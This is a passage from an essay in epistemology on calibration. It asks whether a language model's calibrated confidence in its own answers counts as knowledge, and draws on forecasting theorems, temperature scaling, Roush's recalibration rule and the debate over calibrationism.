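The same result applies to the claim "my answer is right". An agent that learns after each answer whether it was right could become calibrated on any sequence of questions. Unlike the agent with a constant confidence, it wouldn't need to know its overall accuracy beforehand. But Gupta and Ramdas prove that the calibration error generally shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

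Calibration within groups does not rule out such forecasters. Foster and Vohra give an example in which two dry days always follow two wet ones and the forecast is always 0.5. The forecast matches the frequency of rain overall, on odd days and on even days, but it always rains after two dry days. Checking more groups would expose this forecaster, but a cleverer one can pass those checks too. In *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* (2003), Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra constructed a method that is calibrated on any countable collection of subsequences, whatever the outcomes. Sandroni also showed that if a test finishes in finite time and nearly always passes someone who knows the true probabilities, a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can pass it too.

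The forecasters in these theorems are not completely ignorant, since they see every outcome. If an agent's accuracy differs between geography and chemistry, it must have learned the difference from its results to be calibrated within each subject. However, Foster and Vohra point out that calibration only guarantees that forecasts will fit past outcomes when viewed from a distant date. A stronger property, merging, guarantees that forecasts will fit future outcomes.

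This distinction allows a limited defence of premise 2. A fixed temperature involves no coin tosses and no adjustment after each result. If it works on new questions, and later questions resemble them, the agent's confidence should continue to match its accuracy. A reliabilist can reasonably call that confidence justified. The justification comes from the test and from the resemblance between the tested and later questions, so a low calibration error alone would not be enough.

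Calibration is useful to a decision-maker even when it shows no expertise. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) measure its value by regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned by taking the best fixed action at each confidence level. They prove that regret equals the calibration score when the score uses the decision's own gains and losses. For example, the agent that stated 0.95 confidence on a hundred questions and got 70 right lost 15 points under Terven and colleagues' scoring rule. It would have scored zero by abstaining, so its regret was 0.15 per question. Correcting its confidence to 0.70 removes this regret. The guarantee covers every decision with bounded gains and losses, but an agent can have no regret in this sense even if it gives every answer the same confidence.

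### Calibration as a goal

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that calibration is a poor goal. In the short run it rewards hedging. Suppose an agent knows that it has a 0.9 chance of being right on each of five questions and a 0.5 chance on each of five others. If it states those chances, luck alone produces an expected squared calibration gap of 0.034. If it states 0.7 every time, the expected gap is only 0.017, because the total for ten answers is easier to predict than the totals for two groups of five. An agent that wanted a good calibration score would therefore hide what it knew. Hedging worsens the expected Brier score, however, from 0.17 to 0.21.

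Seidenfeld argued that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent set of opinions to another, because every coherent forecaster who learns the outcomes already assigns probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. This follows from a theorem of Dawid's. A forecaster is coherent if their degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. When a coherent forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7, that probability already takes account of everything they know, including all past forecasts and results. They must therefore expect rain on 70 percent of the days to which they give that probability, and over an infinite run they must assign probability 1 to that frequency. The theorem also covers any selection of days made with information available beforehand, such as all the days that follow rain.

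The result is awkward for anyone who wants to learn from mistakes. Dawid imagined a forecaster who gives a middle value for each day's temperature, one that the real temperature is equally likely to exceed or fall below. Over many days, the temperature exceeds the forecast 80 percent of the time. To stay coherent, the forecaster has to treat this as a fluke and not correct tomorrow's forecast in response. Dawid concluded that something was wrong with coherence as a universal standard. In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane defended coherence as only a mild demand for consistency. He added that nobody can state a complete set of probabilities, because that would mean anticipating every future discovery and one's reaction to it.

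Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no coherent set of probabilities can take its own record into account and always end up calibrated, a question Dawid had left open. An agent's certainty that it is calibrated is therefore not evidence that it is, and any justification for that belief has to come from the agent's results.

Dawid wrote that the dilemma does not arise for a constructed system, such as a medical diagnosis program. People never regarded the program as infallible, so they change it when its predictions go wrong. Temperature scaling is a correction of this kind, and it avoids the dilemma because someone other than the agent makes it.

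### Whose knowledge it is

If both premises hold for some class of questions, it follows at most that the agent knows its average accuracy on them, which is different from knowing that a particular answer is right. Someone who knew that about 70 percent of the 200 answers in the table were right would still not know which 60 were wrong. A higher average does not remove the difference. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of a thousand can be 99.9 percent sure that it will lose, but many philosophers deny that he knows it will. An agent whose confidence of 0.999 rests only on its average record is in much the same position.

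The agent may not have a belief about its average accuracy. A confidence of 0.70 in "my answer is right" concerns one answer, and an agent can have it without representing its other answers. Similarly, a thermometer can be accurate to half a degree without representing its own accuracy.

The engineer who fits the temperature has a view about how accurate the model is, and has the graded answers to support it. Two copies of a model, one with T = 1 and the other with a fitted T of 2.59, have the same weights and give the same answers. They differ only in the number the software divides the logits by. It would be strange if that number gave one copy knowledge of its own accuracy that the other lacked.

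A defender could compare the temperature to a pair of glasses. A short-sighted person wearing glasses can see that a bus is coming, and we say that the wearer knows this, not only the optician. By the same reasoning, the agent includes its temperature, and the whole system knows what it reliably reports. The comparison works well for the bus, but knowing how good one's eyesight is also requires a test, such as reading an optician's chart. The argument's conclusion concerns this second kind of belief, since it is about the agent's own accuracy.

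Training can put the correction into the model's weights, which makes it harder to credit the engineer alone. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat calibration as one of several ways to train a model's descriptions of itself to match its behaviour. They note that developers can often check consistency without knowing the right answers. But consistency does not ensure accuracy, so someone or something outside the model still has to mark the answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten and reports a confidence of 0.9 is badly overconfident, even though it describes its behaviour perfectly.

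### An agent that keeps its own record

An agent could do the engineer's job itself by recording its answers, finding out which were right and adjusting its confidence. Foster and Hart show that a simple method works. Whenever the agent is about to state a confidence, it instead states the share of its earlier answers at that confidence that were right. If it has felt 0.9 sure ten times and been right seven times, it states 0.70. If it is right the next time it feels 0.9 sure, the figure becomes 8/11, or about 0.73. In the long run, whatever the questions, this lowers the Brier score by at least the agent's original calibration error and keeps the discrimination its original confidence had. The corrected figures may still be somewhat miscalibrated, and guaranteeing calibration requires randomising.

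The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush argues that rationality requires a correction like this. Her account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* sets out in detail, starts from a calibration curve:

objective probability of q, given that the agent believes q to degree x = y

An eyewitness who is 95 percent sure of an identification may belong to a group that is right only 70 percent of the time at that level of confidence. Under Roush's rule, an agent who learns this should change its degree of belief from 95 to 70 percent. She derives the rule from David Lewis's Principal Principle, which says that one's degree of belief in a claim should equal the objective chance one thinks it has.

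For a question with two options, temperature scaling is a version of Roush's rule in which one number, T, determines the whole curve. The original evidence still matters because the agent's first confidence determines which point on the curve applies. Like a temperature below 1, Roush's rule can also raise confidence when the record shows that the agent is too cautious.

An agent is rarely certain of its own calibration curve, and *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush, 2017) extends the rule to that case. Suppose an agent has a confidence of 0.9. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is right only 70 percent of the time at that level, and a 40 percent chance that it is calibrated. Weighting the two possibilities gives a revised confidence of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.78. Better evidence about its record would move this figure closer to 0.70 or 0.90.

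Roush's account seems to conflict with Dawid's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* says that the account avoids the conflict by explicitly representing judgments about the agent's track record. The agent can coherently be 0.9 sure of an answer and suspect that its answers at that confidence are usually wrong, because coherence alone doesn't tie its degrees of belief to objective probabilities. Treating the 0.9 as an instrument reading and the corrected 0.70 as the agent's belief also helps. Dawid's forecaster has no such intermediate reading, since each forecast already reflects everything the forecaster knows.

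The record used for calibration must not depend on the agent's own judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor with evidence of being unreliable who marks each diagnosis as correct whenever he feels confident in it. He soon has an excellent record and concludes that he is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. A coding agent can avoid it by running automatic tests, but an agent that writes research reports may have nobody to mark them.

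The reference-class problem also returns, because Roush defines the curve for a single claim and nobody has a long record for one claim. The agent must decide which of its past answers resemble the present one. If it chooses sensibly and those answers were graded independently, it can know its average accuracy on such questions, which is enough to support a limited version of the argument's conclusion. Anyone with the same record could know this in the same way, which fits the evidence that most of a model's information about its accuracy is public.

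### The dispute over calibrationism

Philosophers disagree about calibrationism, the view that a rational agent must always match its confidence to its reliability. Roger White described such a rule in 2009, without endorsing it, in a paper about treating oneself and others as thermometers. In *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, Schoenfield (2015) states the view in terms of expected reliability, the probability that it is reasonable for you to assign to your judgment being correct.

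In the standard example, a pilot calculates from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. The readings determine the answer, so anyone who reasons correctly from them will get it right. Ground control then warns her that lack of oxygen at her altitude impairs reasoning, and that pilots in her position get this calculation right only 60 percent of the time. Calibrationists say her confidence should drop to 0.6.

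The pilot might object that her calculation shows enough fuel, so this must be one of the 60 percent. Calibrationists rule this out by requiring her to estimate her reliability independently of that reasoning. They must then say whether the 0.6 goes to the claim she judged to be true or to the claim her evidence supports. Schoenfield calls the first view J-calibrationism and the second E-calibrationism. For two pilots who both judged that they had enough fuel, the table gives the resulting confidence that they do.

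| Pilot | What her instruments support | J-calibrationism | E-calibrationism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculated correctly | Enough fuel | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Made a mistake | Not enough fuel | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Schoenfield objects that J-calibrationism makes it too easy to be rational. If a pilot has good reason to think she is 95 percent reliable, she may be 95 percent confident in her conclusion however badly she reasoned this time. Schoenfield allows for some exceptions, but thinks the view still counts far too many badly reasoned beliefs as rational. E-calibrationism avoids this result, but a pilot who made a mistake cannot follow it, because she would need the correct calculation to know which claim to be 0.6 confident in. Schoenfield also finds it hard to see what would motivate E-calibrationism.

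Only J-calibrationism makes the pilots calibrated in the sense used for language models. If 60 percent of them judge correctly and all are 0.6 confident in their judgment, their calibration error is zero. Under E-calibrationism, every pilot would be 0.6 confident in a claim that is always true, so they would be underconfident by 0.4. Temperature scaling resembles J-calibrationism because it adjusts the confidence in whatever answer the model gave. Schoenfield's objection therefore also applies to a calibrated model, since its confidence can exactly match its past accuracy even if its reasoning on the current question was hopeless.

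Other critics reject both versions. Some hold that the pilot who calculated correctly should stay confident because her evidence still supports her conclusion, even if she should also believe that it may not support it. Sophie Horowitz replies that this pilot would have to regard herself as lucky to have reached the truth, and could use such conclusions to bootstrap her way to trusting her reasoning. González de Prado argues in *Dispossessing Defeat* that a pilot who lowers her confidence is responding properly to her reasons, even if the warning is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* raises the possibility that two incompatible norms apply, one requiring the pilot to believe her conclusion and the other requiring her to suspend judgment.

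Logical truths are a harder case. Climenhaga's (2017) *Comments on Leonard, "A Puzzle about Probabilism"* discusses Anna, who is considering a complicated sentence that is true by logic alone and has learned that she currently solves only 20 percent of such problems. The laws of probability require her degree of belief in any logical truth to be 1, but under calibrationism it should be 0.2 here. Climenhaga suggests that Anna doubts a different claim, "the proposition expressed by that sentence is true", which is not a logical truth, so she can be unsure of it without breaking the laws of probability. The same reply applies to a language model that has just produced a valid proof. The theorem has a probability of 1, but "my answer is right" is a claim about the model, and the model's record on similar proofs is evidence about that claim.
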